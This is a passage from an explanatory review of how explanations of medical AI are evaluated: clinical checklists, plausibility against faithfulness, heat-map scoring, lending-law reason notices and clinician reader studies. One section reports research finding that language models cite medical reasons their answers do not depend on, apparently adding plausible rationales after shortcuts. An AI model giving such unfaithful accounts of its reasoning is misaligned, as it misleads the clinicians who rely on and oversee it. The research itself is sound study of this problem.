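For most items, researchers report a number or a discussion. To measure confidence, for example, they can retrain the model several times and report how much each feature's importance varies. Clinicians rate the three clinical attributes on four-point scales. Relevance runs from "very irrelevant" to "very relevant", coherence from "very incoherent" to "very coherent", and actionability from "not actionable" to "highly actionable". Coherence means agreement with medical knowledge and expert opinion, so it measures plausibility.

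Brankovic and colleagues advise against adding up the three ratings because each measures something different. Suppose a doctor gives age 4 for relevance, 4 for coherence and 1 for actionability, and gives fever 3 on each scale. Both total 9, but the doctor can act only on fever. A total can give at most a general impression of usability. They also recommend asking several experts and reporting how many chose each category. They set no pass mark because the right threshold depends on the use.

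The checklist is weaker on faithfulness because it has no separate item for whether an explanation matches the model. For images, the measures it suggests for "correctness" compare the highlighted area with regions already known to be relevant, which again measures agreement with medical knowledge. Brankovic and colleagues also recommend that dashboards for clinicians show only highly relevant, actionable variables, which could hide a fault in the model. If a model relied on the name of the hospital, for example, a developer who followed this advice would leave that variable off the screen because it is neither highly relevant nor actionable.

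Brankovic and colleagues describe CLIX-M as provisional and want a panel of experts to develop it into a standard. They illustrate its use with hypothetical examples, so it still needs testing on real systems.

### Separate scores for plausibility and fidelity

Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainability*, treat the two qualities separately. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, but their paper doesn't represent FDA policy. They propose four criteria for explanations of medical images: consistency (stability when the image changes slightly), plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. Usefulness is whether an explanation helps clinicians do a task better or faster, and it is the only criterion that requires an experiment with clinicians. They report the scores on a card that also describes the explainer, its intended users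 and its known failures.

Lago and colleagues applied the first three criteria to 150 artificial mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. Because the images were artificial, they knew the exact position of every lesion and could vary the radiation dose, which would be unethical with patients. They compared two ways of making heat maps for a model that detects lesions. Eigen CAM shows the main pattern in the network's internal activity, while Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network and records the effect on the output. Changing the dose or rotating the image noticeably changed the heat maps, even though the model's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation CAM scored higher on plausibility and fidelity.

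One way Lago and colleagues judged fidelity is doubtful. They deleted the most highlighted area of an image and ran the model again. In one example, the prediction stayed the same but the heat map changed a lot, and they count this as a sign of higher fidelity. But an unchanged prediction may mean the model didn't need that area, and the same result would count against the heat map on the comprehensiveness measure. They do recommend checking the model's accuracy alongside the change in the heat map, and they admit that accuracy can fall for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Like CLIX-M, their framework sets no threshold for passing.

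### Plausible explanations that hide the model's reasons

Clinical criteria reward agreement with doctors, but critics object that a plausible explanation may hide what the model used. Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a system whose explanations come from a separate component trained on human-written explanations. The component learns to produce what a person would write, which may not match the model's reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg call it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness, and found that many researchers don't clearly distinguish the two.

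*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) explains that better annotations can't solve the problem, because plausibility scores compare an explanation with what people knew before the model existed and so contain no information about how the model works. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) adds that users could pick up false beliefs from such explanations.

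Language models make this concern more pressing because they can give fluent medical reasons for any answer. In September 2026, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested whether the reasons matter to the answers. They gave six language models 150 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered and named the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again:

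causal faithfulness score = the share of cited concepts whose deletion changes the answer

In one question, a newborn has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o mini chose low parathyroid hormone and cited five concepts. Deleting the heart defect changed its answer, but deleting the facial features or the mother's substance use did not. Three of the five deletions changed the answer, for a score of 60%.

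Over all the models and questions, the score was only 23.3%. It varied with the type of concept:

| Type of concept | Share whose deletion changed the answer |
|---|---|
| Symptoms | 19.2% |
| Pathology | 21.2% |
| Diagnostic | 26.1% |
| Treatment | 31.1% |
| Anatomy | 31.8% |

Bolla and colleagues advise doctors to be especially careful with explanations that rely on symptoms. The figures for symptoms and anatomy come from 156 and 170 concepts, so each could be off by six or seven points either way.

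The test can miss real reasons. The hospital model labels a patient with no fever and normal oxygen "not high", and both facts are good reasons for the label. But changing either one alone leaves the risk at 0.30 and doesn't change the label, so the test would count both reasons as unused. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and a model that used all of them could score zero.

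The test can also mistake random changes in a model's answers for the effect of deleting a concept. Bolla and colleagues had GPT-4o mini reword the questions without changing any clinical detail, which changed between 10% and 51% of the answers, depending on the model. The average over the six models was about 22.5%, almost the same as the 23.3% for deleting a cited concept. The comparison is rough, because rewording alters the whole question and may introduce mistakes, but some of the changes after deletion must be ordinary instability. Some cited concepts are also hard to delete. In the newborn's case, two of the three concepts that counted as causal were diagnoses the model had inferred, and they don't appear in Bolla and colleagues' summary of the question.

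The score was lower for correct answers (21%) than for incorrect ones (40%). Bolla and colleagues suspect that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and then add plausible reasons. Another explanation is that easy questions contain more clues than the model needs, while almost any change can alter an answer the model was unsure of. This would also fit their finding that the score was lower when a model gave the same answer on every run. The study is good evidence that a cited concept often isn't necessary for the answer, but weaker evidence that the model ignored it. None of the six models was among the strongest available in 2026.

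### Why both need measuring

Supporters of clinical criteria accept that plausibility can mislead, and reply that developers must measure both qualities. Each combination calls for a different response:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | The model uses reasons that doctors accept | Doctors may trust a model whose real reasons are bad |
| Implausible | The model has a fault, or has found something new | Doctors may reject a correct output because of a bad explainer |

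A plausibility score can't distinguish between the two cells in a row, and a faithfulness score can't distinguish between the two in a column. Lago and colleagues describe a heat map that highlights patient information printed in the background, much like the example of the hospital's name on the cancer scan.

Researchers disagree about whether to measure faithfulness or plausibility first. Jin and colleagues insist on truthfulness first, because doctors assume that an explanation is true of the model when they judge its plausibility. The five levels of evaluation for prototypes also put faithfulness before experts' ratings. Lago and colleagues put plausibility first, arguing that an implausible explanation may offer little insight however well it matches the model. Developers who followed their order could discard the heat map in Lago and colleagues' own example before checking whether the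 model used the printed information. The risk is smaller if developers judge an explainer by its average plausibility over many scans, but a model that relied on the printed information throughout would lower that average too. Starting with faithfulness avoids the problem with little extra work, because neither test requires a new experiment with clinicians.

### How the annotation and formula change the ranking

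Plausibility scores also depend on how experts mark an image. They may outline a lesion, draw a box around it or mark a single point. Suppose a lesion covers a square of 10 by 10 pixels. One heat map highlights four pixels in the middle, and another highlights a square of 12 by 12 pixels that contains the whole lesion. Two common formulas are

intersection over union = pixels in both the heat map and the annotation / pixels in either

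share inside = highlighted pixels inside the annotation / all highlighted pixels

| Annotation and formula | Small heat map | Large heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Whole lesion, intersection over union | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Whole lesion, share inside | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| One central pixel, intersection over union | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The large heat map ranks far ahead in the first row and behind in the other two. Changing either the formula or the annotation reverses the ranking.

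In November 2026, Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, showed that this happens with real scans. They turned each expert's marking of a region into four annotations (the region, its boundary, a box and a point) and scored four explainers against each. They used four formulas, each in two versions. The "soft" version uses the full range of intensities in the heat map, while the "hard" version first keeps only the strongest part, here the top 10%, and treats all of it as equal. Averaged over the four formulas, the best explainers were:

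| Scans | Version | Region | Boundary | Box | Point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | soft | Guided Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM |
| Brain MRI | hard | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| Chest CT | soft | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |
| Chest CT | hard | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Grad-CAM |

For the brain scans, the winner depended on the version of the formula, not on the type of annotation. For the chest scans, the winner changed only when the hard version was used with a point instead of the other annotations. That result is less certain because only 50 chest scans had annotations.

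Karagoz and colleagues recommend using several formulas and reporting how much the scores depend on the cut-off. They also recommend matching the formula and annotation to the kind of heat map an explainer produces, for example by using regions for explainers that highlight compact areas. Matching makes sense when studying one explainer, but it would make a comparison between several unfair, because each would get the test that suits it best. A hospital could instead choose the annotation that fits the task. If radiologists need to measure a tumour, the annotation should show its full extent, but a point may be enough if they only need to notice it.

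### What radiologists ask for

Developers could also ask clinicians which explanations they want. Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 radiology residents from hospitals in one city. They asked what makes a model explainable and compared the residents with radiologists who had more than ten years of experience.

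| Factor | Residents | Senior radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| The model relies on relevant image features | 70% | 86% |
| Heat maps show where the model's attention lies | 65% | 79% |
| The model gives scores from standard radiological systems | 0% | 86% |

The standard systems include BI-RADS, which radiologists use to grade findings in breast images. The gap between 0% and 86% is so large that the residents may have understood the option differently. Counterfactual examples were the least popular choice, at 33%, although Markus and colleagues had thought them well suited to medicine.

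Of the 46 participants, 42 said explainability was necessary for trust. Yet most also said that a model without it could become part of their work if it was as good as a radiologist. When evaluating a model's outputs, they ranked its performance first, its confidence second and the quality of its explanations third. Explanations may matter most when doctor and model disagree. In that case, 16 of the 20 residents and 10 senior radiologists would study the model's explanation, and only three participants would dismiss its diagnosis outright.

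People can want a type of explanation without being able to use it. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), participants rated the understandability of heat maps at 2.73 on average, below the 3.24 they gave to having no explanation. Simple boxes around the suspicious area scored highest, at 3.67. Participants also found that heat maps slowed them down. These ratings cast doubt on Jin and colleagues' conclusion that heat maps meet the criterion of understandability.

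Researchers have measured whether explanations are safe less often than whether clinicians understand or trust them. A May 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, counted 33 studies with clinicians that measured understandability, 33 that measured trust and six that measured safety. Reader studies can provide some of the missing evidence by testing how explanations affect clinicians' judgements of real cases.

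### Reasons for refusing credit

Lending law puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility to the reader. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant a notice giving the "principal reasons". Shanklin and colleagues trace this duty to 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which regulators implemented through Regulation B. According to the official interpretation, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not omit any factor that was a principal reason. Hiding a factor because the applicant can't act on it, as CLIX-M's dashboard advice would suggest, could therefore break the rule.

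The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and may choose how to select the reasons. Under the official interpretation, for example, it can name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of either applicants who barely passed or all applicants.

The notices have two purposes. Lawmakers expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to state their reasons, which works only if the reasons are true. They also wanted applicants to learn where they fell short, so that they could improve their position or correct mistakes in their records. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau confirmed that lenders must also give reasons for decisions made by complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025 and changed other parts of Regulation B in 2026, but the duty to give accurate reasons remains.

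Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to select the reasons for a machine-learning model, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant can understand, such as credit history.
2. Choose an approved applicant's profile as the baseline.
3. Use Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's score among the factors.
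4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that, of these choices, the law favours a baseline close to the line between approval and refusal. The lender has to explain in the notice why it refused the applicant instead of approving the loan, and the official example uses people who only just passed. A profile near the line also shows applicants what they would have needed to qualify. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a baseline, but the researchers' own illustration uses a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature.

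The reasons for a decision can still be arbitrary when the baseline is near the cutoff. Suppose a lender uses the hospital formula to predict default, replacing age with a short credit history, fever with missed payments and low oxygen with high debts. An applicant with all three problems has a predicted default risk of 0.90, and the lender refuses anyone at 0.50 or above.

| Baseline | Risk | Factor with the largest share |
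|---|---|---|
| No problems | 0.10 | missed payments and high debts, tied |
| Short history, missed payments | 0.40 | high debts |
| Short history, high debts | 0.40 | missed payments |

The last two baselines are equally close to the cutoff but lead to different reasons. The official example avoids this problem by using averages. If the two kinds of applicant are equally common among those who just passed, half of that group have missed payments, half have high debts and all have a short history. Compared with the group's average, the refused applicant falls equally short on payments and debts, but not on history.

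The law gives less guidance on factors that act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, where a higher score is worse, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's score by 4 only when both are present. Late payments and recent credit inquiries affect the score separately.

| Factor | Shapley value | Improvement if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
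| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries, but correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the record of heavy credit use were a mistake, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case but fail when either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty and an applicant has both. Correcting one would leave the penalty in place, so the ranking would attribute none of it to either factor, whereas Shapley values would divide it between them. Shanklin and colleagues find nothing in the rules that settles how to divide a joint effect. A lender that uses Shapley values must therefore justify treating the factors with the largest shares as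 the principal reasons.

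## What explanations change in clinicians' decisions

Clinical checklists can help establish that an explanation is relevant and true, but testing whether it improves decisions requires an experiment with clinicians. In a reader study, clinicians judge cases first alone, then with the model's predictions, and then with its explanations as well. Suppose they judge 70 of 100 cases correctly alone, 80 with the predictions, and 82 with the explanations added. The predictions added ten correct judgements, and the explanations added only the two gained in the last step.

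Studies that don't test a model's predictions alone can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the predictions. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026), 20 physicians predicted whether treatment would control patients' lung cancer. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65% when they received a model's predictions and SHAP scores explaining them. The predictions alone could account for all of that gain.

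When the steps come in a fixed order, practice can also improve the later results. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning clinicians to get predictions with or without explanations, but they then need more participants because the groups may differ in skill. False explanations are another useful control. If they help as much as real ones, the benefit doesn't come from learning how the model works. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026), clinicians chose insulin doses with an AI's help. For ten cases, the researchers shuffled the features and their contributions in the explanations without telling the clinicians.

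### Ten clinicians and a fetal ultrasound model

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues ran all three steps with nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar. Participants estimated fetal age from each of 65 ultrasound images of the head, with at least a day between steps. Sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, so nobody was an expert at judging age by eye.

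The model gave a two-week range, such as 18 to 20 weeks. Its explanations highlighted parts of the image and showed similar parts of training images.

| | Alone | With predictions | With explanations too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Confidence in own estimate (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | | 3.30 | 3.00 |

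The predictions reduced the error significantly, but the further reduction of 1.4 days with explanations could be due to chance. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying its prediction every time.

Six clinicians improved by up to 7.1 days when they got explanations, and four got worse by up to 4.6 days. Nicolson and colleagues tested the average change as if different clinicians had taken part in each of the two steps. Comparing each clinician with themselves, using the ten published changes, gives a range for the average change from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. The study therefore can't rule out a useful benefit or a small harm.

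Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as a clinician's experience or opinion of AI, predicted who would benefit, but clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to improve. One clinician, whose error grew by 4.4 days, had lost interest in the model because of the explanations and stopped looking at its predictions. Some individual changes may be ordinary variation between sessions, which the study can't measure because no clinician repeated the step with predictions alone.

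A larger study with the same three steps had a similar result. According to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans were right 82.5% of the time when working alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. Again, only the gain from adding the predictions was significant.

### Following the model only when it is right

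Ideally, clinicians follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. This is easy to count for a yes/no label. An estimated age is hardly ever exactly right, so Nicolson and colleagues compare the model's error with the clinician's own error before seeing the prediction:

- Appropriate reliance means moving towards the model's estimate when the model was closer to the truth, or not moving when it wasn't.
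- Under-reliance means not moving although the model was closer.
- Over-reliance means moving although the model was no closer.

By this measure, reliance was appropriate for 66% of images with predictions and 69% with explanations, which is not a significant difference. With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance.

The definition counts a move towards the model's estimate as over-reliance if the model's error is larger than the clinician's, even when the move makes the clinician more accurate. Suppose a fetus is 210 days old, the clinician estimates 200 days and the model estimates 222. Moving to 211 would count as over-reliance, although it would reduce the clinician's error from ten days to one.

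The definition also treats a move of one day like a move of twenty. Nicolson and colleagues therefore also report the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

The clinician who moved from 200 to 211 has a weight of 0.5, because 211 is halfway to the model's value. The average weight was 0.65 with predictions and 0.71 with explanations, which again was not a significant difference.

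A single figure for appropriate reliance can hide a dangerous change. Suppose the hospital model labels 80 of 100 patients correctly:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels that doctors follow | 56 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong labels that doctors overrule | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Appropriate reliance | 68% | 76% |

The doctors make more correct decisions in total, but they catch only a third as many of the model's errors as before. They have just become more willing to agree with the model. Researchers can detect this only if they include enough wrong predictions and report the results for them separately.

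### Studies that found benefits

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave 222 physicians chest X-rays with a suggested diagnosis. Some of the X-rays had marks showing where the problem was. The marks improved accuracy by 5.7% among internists and emergency physicians, who have less training in reading X-rays than radiologists. Radiologists' accuracy improved by 3.4%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers didn't test the difference between the two improvements, so the study doesn't establish that the marks help radiologists less.

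All the advice in this experiment was correct, so anything that made physicians more likely to follow it would have improved their accuracy. The marks may have helped them understand the diagnosis or just made it more persuasive.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024) compared separate groups of radiologists who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on diseased and healthy images, was 79.1% with predictions alone and 83.8% with explanations. Both groups correctly identified 90.4% of the diseased images, so the gain must have come from fewer false alarms. The share of healthy images judged correctly was about 68% with predictions alone and 77% with explanations. This is the clearest evidence here that explanations can help specialists.

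The form of an explanation also matters. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which 220 physicians each read eight chest X-rays, six with correct advice and two with wrong advice. One group saw the advice explained by boxes around the areas that supported the suggested diagnosis, and the other by a prototype, a typical X-ray of someone with that diagnosis.

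| Advice | Physicians' accuracy with boxes | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the advice was correct, physicians were significantly more accurate with boxes than with the other form of explanation. When it was wrong, there was no clear difference. Physicians also accepted advice faster with boxes, whether or not it was correct, so the higher accuracy may reflect quicker agreement more than better judgement. All the advice came with an explanation, so the experiment can't show that either form is better than none.

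In both chest X-ray experiments with more than 200 physicians, people prepared the advice in advance. A box around a broken rib helps a doctor find the fracture even if it reveals nothing about how a model works, so better decisions are not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

### Eight sleep scorers and two reference standards

Kraft and colleagues studied eight professionals who mark arousals (brief disruptions of sleep) in brain-wave recordings. An AI suggested where arousals began. A "black box" version gave only the suggestions, while a "white box" version added feature attributions, a chart of the most important signals, the AI's confidence and its decision threshold. The professionals had the AI's help either from the start or when reviewing a recording they had already marked alone.

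The researchers measured accuracy with the F1-score, which is high only if scorers find most of the true events and raise few false alarms. They calculated it against two reference standards, the clinic's routine annotations (the kind used to train the AI) and a consensus built from those annotations and the participants' unaided scoring.

| Reference standard | Scorers alone | Scorers reviewing with AI | AI alone |
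|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic's annotations | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Consensus | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

The AI helped scorers a great deal by the first standard but not at all by the second. With its help, they found more of the consensus events but also marked more false ones. The AI seems to have moved them towards the habits of the clinic that supplied its training data. Agreement among the human scorers was barely above chance, so neither standard is clearly the right one.

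Kraft and colleagues report that explanations improved performance by about 30% during review. This figure compares ratios, in which they divided the scorers' F1-score by the AI's own score on the same recording, using the clinic's annotations:

| AI help | Version | Scorers with AI | AI alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During review | black box | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| During review | white box | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
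| From the start | black box | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| From the start | white box | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 |

The ratio of 0.90 is 30% higher than 0.69, but the scorers' own result rose by only 13%, from 0.52 to 0.59. The rest of the increase comes from the AI's lower score on the white-box recording. When scorers had help from the start, the white-box ratio was higher even though their own result was lower. Kraft and colleagues caution that the ratio measures how closely people work with the AI rather than how accurate they are.

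Each of the four conditions also used a different patient's recording, and all eight scorers scored the same recording in a given condition. The effect of the explanations therefore can't be separated from the difficulty of the recordings. Swapping the recordings between conditions for half the scorers would fix this, but recruiting more scorers wouldn't. The white-box version also included confidence scores, which participants rated as highly as the attributions, so the attributions may not be what helped.

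The clinically important figure is the number of arousals per hour. Explanations had no significant effect on the accuracy of the total count, and they made scorers slower. The median review took 66 minutes with the white box and 38 with the black box, while scoring with help from the start took 36 and 18 minutes respectively. Some of the extra time arose because the study required scorers to engage with the explanations.

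Participants nevertheless much preferred the white box. They rated their trust in it at 8.8 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the black box, and all eight said the explanations helped them check the AI's suggestions.

### When the model is wrong

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations keep clinicians from being misled by a faulty model. They showed 457 hospital clinicians descriptions, chest X-rays and other data for patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, one of which favoured pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. The explanations were heat maps, which for the biased models highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, so clinicians had a chance to notice the fault.

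Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points:

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models worsened clinicians' decisions far more than the standard model improved them. Heat maps showed clinicians evidence of a fault, but this was not enough to make them reject the prediction. The maps reduced the harm by about two points, which was not significant.

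The main result of *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* is more alarming, with 50% of surveyed physicians trusting false AI diagnoses. The 33 participants, 15% of whom were medical students, saw one correct and one wrong diagnosis for each of eight types of explanation, and for no explanation.

The researchers apparently inferred this trust from participants' diagnoses, which they sorted into correct, partly correct and false. But a physician who misread the X-ray independently would be counted the same as one who trusted the AI. Asking participants to diagnose the same images without AI would have helped distinguish these cases, but the survey reports no such baseline. Only 12% of participants specialised in radiology, so unaided mistakes were probably common. Physicians often gave wrong answers even with the explanations they liked best. With a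 box and a written report, 32% of diagnoses were false and another 20% were only partly correct.

Familiar explanations may make wrong advice more persuasive. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* summarises a 2026 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues on explanations written by language models. Radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when the model presented a differential diagnosis, a list of possible conditions of the kind doctors use themselves.

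### How the designs compare

The studies differ in what they held constant, and each design leaves a different gap:

| Study | Clinicians | Held constant | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal ultrasound | 10 | people, images, predictions | explanations always came last |
| Brain scans | 35 | people | explanations always came last |
| X-rays with or without marks | 222 | cases, advice | all advice was correct |
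| X-rays with boxes or prototypes | 220 | cases, advice | no group without explanations |
| Sleep recordings | 8 | people, AI model | each condition had its own recording |
| Deliberately biased models | 457 | cases, predictions | written cases instead of real patients |
| Survey on false diagnoses | 33 | people | no diagnoses without AI |

The smaller studies mostly used working models and collected detailed data on each person, but they could detect only large effects. The larger ones could detect smaller effects, but each clinician judged only a few prepared cases. None of the seven followed clinicians over months of use, when they might learn to read the explanations or stop looking at them. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found a low risk of bias in only eight studies (15.7%), including the study of neurosurgeons.

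### Why trust, confidence and accuracy come apart

In the survey by Ketabi and colleagues, radiologists' most common reason for wanting explanations was to have confidence and trust in using a model. Reader studies suggest that neither feeling is a good guide to whether explanations improve decisions. In the ultrasound study, confidence was slightly higher with explanations, but trust and accuracy didn't change significantly. In the sleep study, trust rose clearly, but the evidence for better scoring was weak.

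One reason is that trust is an attitude towards the model, confidence is a belief about one's own answer, and accuracy depends on the patient's true condition. Gaube and colleagues labelled the same advice as coming from either an AI or a human radiologist. The AI label raised radiologists' confidence by 0.32 points on a seven-point scale but did not significantly improve their accuracy. Among the other physicians, the marks on the X-rays improved accuracy but had almost no effect on confidence.

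Practice can also raise confidence. By the last step of the ultrasound study, participants were doing the task for the third time. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that this explains the higher confidence of those who found the explanations unhelpful.

A good explanation may reduce trust. If it exposes a mistake, the clinician should trust the model less, at least for that patient. In interviews for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), a study of cancer staging, radiologists had more confidence in the AI when one type of explanation matched what they saw in the scan, and less when it exposed an error. If explanations are judged by average trust scores, that loss of confidence is counted as a failure.

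High trust can also accompany poor decisions. One sleep scorer, who said the AI had marked 95% of arousals correctly, accepted most of its suggestions during review. This scorer's false alarms, measured against the consensus, rose from 156 to 236, the most of any participant.

Researchers also use the word "trust" for different measurements. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (2024) reviewed seven medical imaging studies. Four found that explanations increased trust, two found little or no effect and one was unclear. Some of these studies asked physicians directly whether explanations increased their trust, while another used confidence in the diagnosis as a substitute. The survey of 33 physicians used the diagnoses themselves to measure trust. Combining such results can make studies seem to disagree about trust when they measured different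 things.

Making a model's reasons resemble a doctor's may not increase trust much. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) compared the skin features that clinicians and an AI gave as reasons for their diagnoses. When they agreed on the diagnosis, the correlation between how much their reasons overlapped and how much the clinicians trusted the AI was only 0.087.

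Measuring whether trust is deserved requires comparing it with how often the model is right. Of the 57 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), 11 reported that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. In three of those 11, clinicians still sometimes relied on the AI too much, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or time was short.
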